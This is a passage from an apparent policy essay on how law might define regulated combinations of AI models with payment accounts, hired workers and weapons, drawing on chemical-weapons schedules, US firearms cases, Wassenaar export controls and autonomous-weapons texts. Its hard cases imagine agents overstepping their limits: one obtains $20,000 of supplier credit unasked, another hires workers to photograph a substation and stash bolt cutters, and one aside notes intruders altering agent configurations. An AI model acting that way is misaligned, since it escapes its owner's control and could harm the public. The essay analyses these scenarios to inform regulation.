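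An OPCW decision also has to become national law before a factory owner has to follow it. In its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (July 2025), the OPCW was still asking governments whether they had put the 2009 rule into effect. Until they all have, identical factories in different countries may have different duties. A chemist can measure concentration in an afternoon, so a lack of instruments doesn't explain the delay. The 2009 decision mentions the economic and administrative implications for states, which were probably a large part of the difficulty.

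### Plants that could make something else

A list of substances also misses a factory that makes nothing on the list but could easily switch to making something that is. The treaty therefore has a fourth category for plants that make "discrete organic chemicals". The Australian Government's *Notification of a Facility Producing Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals* defines these as compounds of carbon, apart from its oxides, sulfides and metal carbonates, that can be identified by name and structure. These compounds include an enormous number of ordinary products.

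These plants are included because of their "versatile production capabilities", according to the UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016). The lower threshold for phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine follows the same reasoning, since those elements are common in the nerve agents and mustards on Schedule 1. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons, such as fuels, don't have to be listed.

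The duties are correspondingly light. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX* requires a state to report each site's name, owner, location and main activities, the approximate number of these plants at the site, and the broad range its output falls within. The state doesn't have to name each chemical. If inspectors come, they aim in particular to verify that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals, and especially that it isn't making any.

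This category accounts for most declared sites, at least in India. NACWC's *Declarations* lists 680 facilities for 2023, with 602 in the fourth category, 2 in Schedule 1, 36 in Schedule 2 and 40 in Schedule 3. Regulating what a plant could do therefore covers far more sites than regulating what it handles, and very few of them are likely to have any connection with weapons.

Tonnage is also a crude measure of versatility. A small plant that changes products every month may be easier to convert than a huge one that has made the same product for thirty years. The drafters used output because companies already record it. As a result, a flexible plant that makes 150 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals can stay entirely outside the system.

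### Novichok and the slow list

The schedules that entered into force with the treaty in April 1997 did not change until June 2020 (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). During those years, there were published claims that Soviet scientists had worked on a group of nerve agents, the Novichoks, that were more toxic than those on Schedule 1. The claims led to no change in the list.

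On March 4, 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A second exposure, in nearby Amesbury that June, killed one person. OPCW laboratories confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was not on any of the Convention's schedules. Britain said it was highly likely that Russia was implicated, and Russia called the accusation unfounded.

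The attack was unlawful even though the schedules did not list the chemical. Poisoning someone isn't a permitted purpose, so under Article II the agent was a chemical weapon from the moment anyone made it for that. But because it was unlisted, the routine duties for Schedule 1 did not apply, and a laboratory could work with it without the yearly declarations or inspections that sarin would have required.

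States can change the schedules more easily than the treaty itself. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV*, an ordinary amendment fails if a single state votes against it, and every state that votes for it must then ratify it. A change to the schedules follows a faster procedure, in which an objection only sends the proposal to the Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands used this procedure to propose adding two families of Novichoks. The dates below come from the two decisions in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) and from the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

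| Step | Time limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| States submit a proposal | None | October 16, 2018 |
| OPCW's Director-General evaluates it | 60 days from receipt | December 14, 2018 |
| Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | January 14, 2019 |
| States may object | 90 days from the recommendation | One state objected |
| Conference decides | Next session | November 27, 2019 |
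| Director-General notifies all states | None | December 10, 2019 |
| Change enters into force | 180 days from notification | June 7, 2020 |

The change took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack, even though officials met every deadline. Even with no objection, the time limits add up to about a year. Russia objected at first and proposed its own additions. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position after other states accepted a version of its proposal. The Conference adopted both proposals on the same day.

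The treaty also had no explicit rules for laboratories that were already working with a newly listed chemical. Its deadlines covered only facilities that existed when a state joined and new ones that had not yet opened. The OPCW's staff had to work out what applied from provisions written for other situations, and told states to declare such laboratories by October 2, 2020 if the work was to continue into 2021. Drafters who expect a list to grow would do better to include rules for existing work from the start.

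An earlier listing probably would not have prevented the attack. A government that runs a secret weapons programme is unlikely to declare it just because the chemical has been added to a schedule. Listing is more useful for making honest laboratories visible, and for making it harder for a dishonest one to explain why it has the chemical if inspectors find it.

The new entries were also incomplete. In August 2020, about two months after they took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that appears to fall outside them. Kelle concludes that lists are inherently limited as a way to apply a general ban, and recommends that states reaffirm and clarify the general-purpose criterion.

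### Chlorine

Chlorine shows a different weakness, because it was already well known as a weapon. Armies used it in the First World War, and industry makes it in large commercial quantities, so it seems to meet the criteria for Schedule 3, but it is not on any schedule. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* names it as an unscheduled chemical of concern that is very widely used in industry and has recently been used as a weapon again.

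That recent use was in Syria. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a commentary from the time of the OPCW's investigation into the April 7, 2018 attack on Douma, says chlorine is a chemical weapon if someone releases it in war, in an act of terrorism or in any other deliberate attempt to harm. The purpose test therefore covers chlorine even though the schedules do not list it.

Putting chlorine on Schedule 3 might not have achieved much, because a declaration that a plant made 50,000 tonnes in a year would hardly help anyone find a few diverted cylinders. For vulnerable chemicals like chlorine, the OPCW suggests policies to improve security and limit diversion, which could include declaration and reporting requirements, codes of practice and export controls. A state could apply these to people who store or sell chlorine as well as to the plants that make it.

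### Lessons for drafting

A list alone would have allowed both the Salisbury poison and the chlorine attacks, so a drafter should back the list with a purpose test. But a purpose test would be a poor rule on its own, because it applies to everything in principle and an honest company could not tell from it what to report or when. It also tends to resolve cases after an attack, when the purpose has become obvious. The list gives officials a reason to inspect a site before anything has gone wrong.

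Regulating a weapon's parts as well as the assembled weapon stops people from avoiding the rule by keeping the parts in different buildings. Such a rule also needs a condition that exempts ordinary goods. Article II uses intended purpose for chemicals and specific design for hardware. Design is easier to check because an inspector can examine a shell, but a design test doesn't work for goods that take the same form in lawful and unlawful use. The drafters could not apply it to chlorine for this reason, and a general-purpose AI model would raise the same difficulty.

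Graded thresholds place the heaviest duties on a small number of sites and light duties or none on the rest. They work as well as they do because chemicals are measured by weight, which can be added up and compared across countries and owners. Even so, member states took more than twelve years to agree on the concentration below which a mixture is exempt. Setting thresholds for combinations of software and machinery would first require finding something to measure.

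## What counts as a regulated combination

A threshold can't be applied to a combination without deciding what belongs to it, and combinations have no natural boundaries. An office system that buys printers, for example, consists of a model, some written instructions, a browser, a bank login and a manager who may not be paying attention. Its owner can replace any of these in an afternoon. A statute therefore has to define each part and the connections between them, and almost any definition will leave out something dangerous or include something harmless.

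### Which model counts

Suppose a law requires registration of a particular model once someone connects it to a payment account. A company then trains a copy of that model a little further (fine-tunes it) on old purchase orders. If the law treats the copy as a new model, the company has avoided registration with a few hours' work. If the law treats it as the same model, regulators need a test for sameness that can also classify heavily retrained copies and small models that imitate large ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles variants by listing families of molecules with a common structure, but there is no agreed equivalent for models.

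Widening the rule to the whole system makes this problem worse. Stix and colleagues count retrieval databases and certain kinds of prompts as parts of an AI system. That makes sense in a risk assessment, because new instructions can change what a system does. But if a register used the same definition, editing one sentence of the instructions would create a new system to register.

It is easier for the law to leave the model unnamed and cover any trained model whose output starts an action or sets its terms, such as the payee and amount of a payment. Fine-tuning a model then doesn't affect whether it is covered. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give some support for this approach. They note that a single model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and the tools around it, so an official would learn rather little from the model's name alone.

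A definition that does not name a particular model also covers much older software. Trading programs that use machine learning would be included, and legislators would have to exempt them expressly if they thought financial regulators already supervised them adequately. The word "starts" excludes the trained models that banks use to stop suspicious payments without anyone approving each stop, because those models only block payments that someone else began. A standing order for the rent is also excluded, since it involves no trained model.

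### When a person's approval is real

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a six-level scale on which a level-three system does most tasks alone but relies on its principal for "critical determinations". A level-four system needs no help in certain circumstances, and its principal keeps oversight in the rest. These levels describe whole systems, but the printer system may ask for approval before it pays and never before it emails a supplier, so no single level fits it. Somebody would also still have to decide which determinations are critical. A statute needs a narrower test, such as whether a person approved a particular payment.

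It can be hard to tell whether a person is really checking what a system does. Suppose a manager has to approve each payment. On the last day of the quarter, the manager receives 400 requests, each with a one-line summary written by a model, and approves them all in twenty minutes. At three seconds each, the manager would probably have missed a wrong one.

Three conditions would help, and an inspector could check them in the software. The person should see the payee and amount on the bank's own screen, because a manager who reads only the model's summary has not checked the payment itself. The payment should fail unless the person acts. A setting that approves everything in advance should not count as approval, because experienced users of coding agents routinely switch such settings on. These conditions would not show whether the manager was paying attention. A law could cap approvals per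 hour, but any figure would be arbitrary, and a pace that suits printers would be far too fast for munitions.

### One tool or every tool

The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what it can do. An agent with fifty tools that only read databases is more limited than one with a single tool that runs code. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", and the MCP documentation notes that a server on the user's machine "runs with your user account permissions". A tool that runs code on a clerk's laptop can therefore access roughly whatever the clerk can.

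Browsers raise the same problem, because a list of an agent's connections might show a browser and no bank, even though the agent could reach one through the browser. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, says the newest agents can use a computer as a person would and don't need a programming interface.

Khoo and colleagues recommend classes of action that would avoid this problem. They include running code, controlling a computer by mouse and keyboard, and conducting business transactions (exchanges of money, services or commitments with outsiders). A statute could use business transactions as its trigger.

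Suppose a finance clerk installs an agent to tidy spreadsheets and leaves the browser logged in to the company's bank. The agent has no payment tool, but it can click "transfer". A rule based on the actions a system can take would cover this agent as a payment system, even though a rule based on its tools would treat it as a spreadsheet assistant. The rule based on actions seems right, because a mistaken click would move real money. The agent is covered because of the login, since it couldn't pay anybody without one. If the bank sends a code to the clerk's phone before every transfer, the agent can't pay alone and the setup falls outside the rule.

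### Hired people and other agents

An agent can also act through people. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire them for errands. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes its programming interface, its MCP server and its escrow system for payment. Within two weeks, the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries. The jobs include taking photographs and attending meetings, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). The paper argues that an agent gains all the physical abilities of the people it hires, including driving and moving objects.

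The law has to distinguish these workers from people who merely read a chat program's output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the term "mediated" for environments that an agent can affect only through human intermediaries. For the same degree of control, they rate the potential impact of a mediated environment one step below that of a physical one and one step above that of a simulation. Rating it below a physical environment makes sense when the intermediary exercises judgement, as when a manager reads advice about printers and can reject it. But a worker who gets $30 to photograph a gate probably doesn't know what the picture is for, and so has little basis for refusing.

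A statute could therefore count a person as part of the connection if the system pays them to follow its instructions. This would leave out people who act on the system's free advice and people it deceives. The second omission is troubling because a deceived employee with a bank password may do far more damage than a paid stranger with a camera.

The intermediary may also be software. Suppose a firm's model publishes share tips, and a thousand subscribers have set up simple programs that buy whatever it recommends. The firm has no brokerage account and the subscribers have no model, so an official who looked at either side alone would find no combination. But the model's output is moving money without anyone's approval. The law should count this as a combination, however many programs or agents the output passes through before it reaches the account. It would be fairest to put the duty on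 the subscribers, since they made the connection and the firm may not know which of its customers trade automatically.

### Linked, linkable or running

A law could treat a combination as existing only while it runs. An agent that pays suppliers for ninety seconds every night would then be a regulated combination for about nine hours a year. An inspector who came during the day would find no regulated combination to inspect, and the owner could end the duty to comply at any time by stopping the program.

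It is more practical to count a combination from the moment someone links its parts. *Detecting Shadow AI* treats an agent's configuration files as evidence that the agent is installed and set up, even when it is not running. However, the files can be wrong about what the agent can reach. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes modifying an agent's configuration, so an intruder could create a combination without the owner's knowledge. An agent that can run code could also write its own connection during a task.

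If the law instead covers parts that someone *could* link, it closes these gaps but applies to a huge number of people. Anyone with an AI chat subscription and a bank account, for example, has the parts for a system that can make payments. American courts have decided a similar question about guns.

### Guns in pieces

The National Firearms Act taxes machine guns, short-barreled rifles and several other weapons, and requires their registration. Its definitions, in section 5845 of GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, treat parts differently for different weapons. The definition of a machine gun includes "any combination of parts from which a machinegun can be assembled" if one person possesses or controls the parts, regardless of what they were designed for or what anyone plans to do with them. The definition of a rifle doesn't mention combinations of parts.

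That silence led to *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992). The company made a pistol called the Contender and, for a short time in 1985, a kit with a shoulder stock and a 21-inch barrel. Fitting both parts made the pistol a long rifle, which the Act doesn't regulate, but fitting the stock and keeping the pistol's 10-inch barrel made it a short-barreled rifle, which requires registration and a $200 tax. Either conversion took a few minutes. The government told the company that the pistol and kit together were already a regulated firearm, so the company paid the tax on one set and sued for a refund.

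The company won in the appeals court, which held that a regulated firearm "must exist in fact" (Justia). The Supreme Court upheld the result 5–4, but the majority didn't agree on a reason (FindLaw). Justice Souter, writing for three justices, rejected the idea that a rifle exists only after assembly. In his view, parts that can only make a regulated gun already count as one, and so does an ordinary gun packaged with parts whose only use is to convert it into a regulated gun. The Contender kit was different because it was obviously useful to people who wanted a pistol and a lawful long rifle. Souter found the Act ambiguous about such a kit. Because violators faced up to ten years in prison without proof that they had acted willfully, he applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

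Justices Scalia and Thomas would have required assembly. Congress had written "combination of parts" into the definitions of machine guns, silencers and destructive devices, and they gave weight to the phrase's absence from the definition of a rifle. Scalia also thought the company had not intended anyone to make a short rifle, citing a warning carved into the stock against using a barrel under 16 inches. Souter replied that letting a maker escape liability with a carved warning would cross "the line between lenity and credulity".

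Justice White, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the Act makes no distinction based on how useful the extra parts are. In White's view, the ruling closed one loophole and opened another just as large, because a maker could avoid the Act by adding the parts for a lawful gun to the box. A seller of AI systems could similarly supply a payment agent with an approval screen, knowing that nearly every customer will turn it off.

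A general-purpose model, a browser and a bank account are almost always a mixed kit like the Contender's. On Souter's reasoning, a statute that didn't mention parts probably wouldn't cover them until someone combined them. Legislators who want to cover uncombined parts would have to say so explicitly, as Congress did for machine guns.

The second case concerned kits for making untraceable "ghost guns" at home. Police sent about 1,600 such guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. A different statute, the Gun Control Act of 1968, covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In 2022, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) adopted a rule applying that language to some kits. Manufacturers and others argued that the Act could never cover a kit, but seven Supreme Court justices rejected that argument in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

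Justice Gorsuch based his analysis on one product, the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contains every part of a pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit used common tools to make a working gun from it in 21 minutes. Gorsuch reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured thing for an unfinished one if its function is obvious, as when a friend calls a box from IKEA a table. The Act also counts starter guns, which normally fire blanks, as weapons. An unskilled person can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour, so a kit that takes no more time or skill must also be readily convertible.

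The Supreme Court didn't decide how incomplete a kit can be and still count as a firearm. Justice Gorsuch compared the question to taking grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap, and left it for later cases. The challengers had argued that no kit could ever qualify, so one clear example was enough to defeat their challenge. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that parts kits "do not meet the statutory definition" (Washington Examiner, *Supreme Court upholds Biden-era ATF rule for 'ghost guns'*).

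The ATF judges whether an unfinished gun can "readily" be completed by the time, ease, expertise and equipment required, and by whether the missing parts are available. These factors separate a nearly finished pistol from a block of metal, but they would separate little in software. Connecting a model to an account may take a few minutes and no special skill, and the model can write the code. If an hour's work counts as "readily", most people with a chat subscription and online banking already have a regulated combination. Access would be a better test than effort, because nobody can make a payment without a working password or key.

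The argument from obvious function also covers only some combinations. A product that comes with a bank connector and instructions for unattended payments, and lacks only the customer's password, is a lot like "Buy Build Shoot", but a model and a browser that happen to be on the same laptop are not.

### Designed for, intended for, capable of

These statutes use three tests, alone or in combination, and small differences in how they combine them matter. The machine gun definition covers parts "designed *and* intended" for conversion. The definition of destructive devices, such as bombs and grenades, covers parts "*either* designed *or* intended" for conversion, but only if someone could readily assemble the device from them. The destructive device definition also exempts devices that were neither designed nor redesigned as weapons.

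| Test | What an official asks | What it misses | What it sweeps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for | What did the maker build this to do? | General-purpose models and browsers that a user turns to payments or weapons | A purpose-built payment agent that its owner has never connected |
| Intended for | What does this person plan to do with it? | Accidents, concealed plans, and agents that find their own way to an account | Someone with an announced plan and a set-up that barely works |
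| Capable of | What could this do as it stands, or with a little work? | A system that lacks one password, or whose parts have different owners | The clerk's spreadsheet agent, and many office computers like it |

Design is the easiest of these to prove by examining an object, but AI systems have several designers. The developer built the model for almost any use, while the firm that wrote the surrounding software may have built it only to pay invoices. A design test therefore works tolerably well for that software but badly for the model. The EU's AI Act relies on the purpose that a provider specifies, which mixes design with intention. Intention is the most relevant to blame but the least useful to an inspector, and an agent can wrongly empty an account even if its owner never intended it to.

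Defining a combination by its capability suits accidents best, which is a strong reason to prefer that definition here. The definition can cover too much, but the machine gun clause shows one way to limit it, by requiring that a single person possess or control all the parts. As Souter noted in the opinions on FindLaw, the parts then don't have to be near each other. However, two partners could avoid the clause by each holding half. The Chemical Weapons Convention's phrase "together or separately" covers a state that stores its parts in different depots, and a law on combinations would need similar words for people acting together.

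Owners could also split the amounts. If the law applies above $10,000 a day, a firm could give its agent twelve accounts with a limit of $9,000 each. Under Souter's opinion, failing to pay a tax that applies is evasion, but everyone has the right to arrange their affairs to stay outside the tax. By that reasoning, the firm has done nothing wrong unless the statute adds the accounts together.

### How a definition by function caught the defenders

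Legislators might try to avoid arguments about purpose by describing what the technology does. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, tried this in 2013 with "intrusion software". The drafters wanted to curb exports of surveillance products such as FinFisher, whose makers marketed it to secret police agencies, according to Just Security. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* describes the difficulty of writing language broad enough to cover variants of the targeted products but specific enough to exclude everything else.

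To count as intrusion software, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter "the standard execution path of a program" so that the program would run instructions from outside. States controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't control the intrusion software itself, apparently so that researchers could go on exchanging samples of malicious code.

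Much defensive work fits this description. Many computers place a program's components at unpredictable locations in memory so that attackers can't find them. Engineers who repair a server without switching it off also need to find those components, so their software scans the memory, defeats the protection and redirects the running program to the repaired code. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) describes this technique, as well as programs that automatically generate working attacks so that developers can tell which of their many bugs are dangerous. A control on "generating" intrusion software applies directly to those programs.

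The drafters had foreseen part of the problem and exempted debuggers, which programmers use to find faults, and two other kinds of product. Bratus and colleagues answer that the definition covers basic operations, while the exemptions cover whole products. If a researcher releases a debugger's working core without its graphical interface, a judge might decide that it isn't a debugger. Programmers make progress by combining components in unexpected ways, and a list of exemptions permits only the combinations that were important when it was written. A list of regulated AI combinations would become outdated just as quickly if it named particular sets of tools.

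The definition didn't avoid the question of purpose either. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, focuses on the word "standard". Nothing in a program's code marks one execution path as standard. The only standard is what the programmers meant the program to do, which they often can't state precisely. A statute that regulates AI systems for acting outside their "normal" function would face the same problem.

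The United States proposed its version of the control in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many of them about damage to legitimate security research. It went back to the other countries instead of amending its own proposal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the renegotiated text of December 2017 made three main changes:

- It used the term "command and control" to aim more precisely at tools that people can use maliciously.
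- It exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.
- It exempted products that do no more than deliver basic software updates.

The American rule followed in October 2021 and took effect on March 7, 2022, after a postponement reported by International Trade Insights. It added a license exception that allows exports to most destinations. Exporters can't use it for certain customers, or if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the system owner's authorization. For the product categories that already existed, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted 980 shipments in 2020, of which 120 would need a license under the new rule.

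After more than eight years, the control depended on function, purpose and the customer. The authorization test is probably the best part to borrow. A security tester and a burglar may use identical software, but only the tester can show the owner's written permission.

### A candidate definition and three hard cases

The following definition uses capability as its main test. It relies on a separate list of actuators with thresholds, such as accounts that can pay out more than $10,000 a day.

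A regulated combination exists when the output of a trained model can start an action by a listed actuator, or set the terms of that action, and no person has to approve the action first. For this purpose:

1. Any trained model counts, including a fine-tuned copy.
2. The output may reach the actuator through a tool, a browser, other software, another agent, or a person whom the system pays to follow its instructions.
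3. Approval counts only if the person sees the details from a source other than the model, and the action fails without it.
4. The combination exists from the moment the software has working access to the actuator, whether or not it is running.
5. Parts without working access count only if one person, or several acting together, control all of them and somebody designed or configured them to work together.
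6. Limits apply to the total across all the actuators that one person, or several acting together, control.
7. Testing a computer system's security is exempt if the system's owner has authorized the test.

Clause five uses design to limit the capability criterion. It covers a ready-made payment agent that lacks only a password, once the customer also has the account, but not an ordinary household with a chat subscription and a bank account. Only clause seven includes intention, in a form that someone can document.

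A hospital hires a security testing firm whose agent attacks the hospital's network without asking before each step. If the list includes the ability to change other people's computers, the combination meets the main test, but the hospital's written authorization exempts it. If the agent strays onto the machines of a supplier that never agreed, the exemption does not cover what it does there. The definition gets this case right, although an authorization could be forged and a very small firm might not know which machines its client owns.

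Suppose a company gives a research assistant a browser and an email address but no means of payment. Asked to obtain some data, the agent opens an account with an online seller, which gives new business customers $20,000 of credit, and places an order. Under clause four, the combination begins when the seller grants the credit. This identifies the combination correctly but doesn't regulate it in time, because the company doesn't know it has anything to register and the order may go through in the same minute. Legislators could allow a few days' grace from the time the owner finds out, but that would reward owners who don't check on their agents. Applying the clause to every agent that might get credit would cover nearly every agent with a browser.

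An agent with $300 a day to spend hires one person to photograph the gates of an electricity substation, another to buy bolt cutters and a third to leave the bolt cutters behind a fence. Under clause two, the workers count as a route to an actuator, but none of them operates anything on the list and the payments are far below the limit, so the definition does not cover this case. A limit low enough to cover it would also cover the office printer system, and adding hired workers to the list would cover every agent that books a plumber. No worker knows about the other two jobs, though the marketplace operator might if the agent placed all three through the same account.

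## Rules for autonomy joined to weapons

Governments have already drafted a definition of one regulated combination, the weapon that picks its own targets. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. On the night of September 4, 2026, the group adopted a report by consensus. The report has no legal force, but Austria and Russia both accepted a text that covers autonomy and weapons in combination, though they disagree about what should follow from it.

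### The UN text, clause by clause

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated December 18, characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons and "technological components". The parts can be physically separate, so a drone with a camera, a computer in a truck that analyses the images and a launcher on a hill could be a single system if they work as one.

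The word "integrated" leaves a gap, however. An army could keep its launchers in a depot and its targeting software on a server, and the draft would probably not apply until the army installed the software on the first day of a war. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem with the words "together or separately", which the draft lacks.

The combination must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target", and it must be able to do all three. A camera that points out tanks to a human gunner doesn't engage them, and a missile that flies to coordinates an officer typed in doesn't select them. A pressure mine engages whoever steps on it, but it is hard to argue that it identifies or selects anyone.

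The system must also do this "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". Instructions given before the attack don't count as intervention. If an officer orders a drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley over the next two hours, the draft expressly includes that drone, even though a person set the parameters of the target. It also includes weapons that can be used without killing anyone, for example to wreck a radar, despite the word "lethal" in the name. The last sub-paragraph lets states modify the characterization or exclude certain types of system later.

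No clause sets a threshold for the model's capability, such as a test score or an amount of training compute, and the weapon doesn't need a trained model at all. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an American official who expected that some autonomous weapons would not use AI. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably autonomous under the similar American definition. Because the text doesn't specify a model, its drafters didn't have to decide whether a fine-tuned copy is a new one, and progress in AI won't make the text obsolete. But the text also treats a thirty-year-old drone the same as one running the latest model.

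By September the characterization had become paragraph 25 of the group's report. On the last day the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" govern the whole paragraph, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's primary function or the purpose of its design. The chair didn't discuss the phrase "functionally integrated combination", so the December draft remains the better guide to that phrase.

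A capability test matters most for weapons that could act alone but whose owners don't let them. Just Security gives the example of the defense company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still decides whether to attack each target. On the chair's reading, the drone would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon because it can attack without that approval, even though it isn't permitted to. Such a broad test makes sense for weapons because a unit under fire could drop the approval step in seconds, with no inspector nearby. It would be too broad for payments, since almost any agent with a browser and a logged-in user can make them, whatever approvals its owner requires.

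Paragraph 25 seems to exclude weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this applies only if the personnel determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they only name a class, such as tanks, and the system chooses among them, the characterization still covers the weapon.

### What the text requires

The December draft prohibits the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. For other such weapons, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They can do this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and by preventing the system from significantly changing its own mission. The draft sets no numbers for these limits, so each state would decide for itself how many attacks to allow.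 A state could keep a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war only for training and developing countermeasures, and only in the smallest quantity necessary. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets laboratories keep small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks.

The September report is weaker. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version has no references to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Without the references to design and development, the report provides less basis for imposing duties before a weapon is ready to use, when changing it would be cheapest.

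The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) endorsed the characterization but also wanted the rules to depend on the target. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A weapon that learned to attack the bus during that time might later hit it when it is carrying civilians again, whereas a tank remains a military object. The proposal would make the rule more precise only if the weapon can reliably distinguish military objects from civilian ones, such as a tank from a tractor.

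### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 policy of the same name. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version, as quoted by FAS, had "human operator". A law on combinations should keep the word "human", because one AI agent can now supervise another and might otherwise count as the operator.

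A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This category includes remotely operated armed drones, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes in a critical review of the directive. The idea of a specific group is close to the one in paragraph 25 and has the same difficulty. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, and whether the commander who approved the formation as a target is responsible if the drones then hit something they may not lawfully attack.

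The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains. It does require senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless the weapon qualifies for an exemption, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023). Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Cyber weapons are exempt, as are weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The last exemption is quite well drawn, because it depends on what the weapon attacks, what it protects and whether somebody supervises it. A missile may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, and shooting it down is unlikely to kill a bystander.

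According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to help officials through the review, but no major new limits. Outsiders can't easily tell how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. A rule on payment agents could hardly rely on this approach, because the Defense Department both regulates and uses the weapons.

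On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered another update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, but there is no sign yet of a published revision. Yearly reviews would help the definitions keep up with the technology, but a company that takes five years to build a weapon could see its obligations change several times. In a June letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

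### A drone and a gun

Congress has also banned civilians from flying armed drones. Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 applies to any drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon", unless the Federal Aviation Administration has authorized the flight. It sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Its definition of a dangerous weapon, taken from another statute, covers anything readily capable of causing death or serious injury, except small pocket knives.

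This rule regulates a combination without testing for autonomy or intelligence. A person may own a drone and a pistol but may not fly the drone with the pistol attached, whether by remote control or using an AI model. A police officer can usually see whether a drone is carrying a gun, which is much easier than finding out who or what selects its targets. The ban applies to operating the drone, so attaching the pistol and storing the drone doesn't violate it.

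Such a simple ban works because civilians rarely have a good reason to arm a drone, and the agency can authorize exceptions. It resembles the rules for Schedule 1 chemicals, which have little or no peaceful use. A ban on connecting models to bank accounts would be just as easy to write but would stop much ordinary business.

The three rules give different results in the following cases.

| Case | UN text | Directive 3000.09 | US armed-drone ban |
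|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist steers a drone with a pistol by remote control | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
| A US Army drone searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds | Applies | Requires senior review | Does not apply |
| A US Navy gun shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Probably applies, unless states later exclude such systems | Exempt from senior review | Does not apply |
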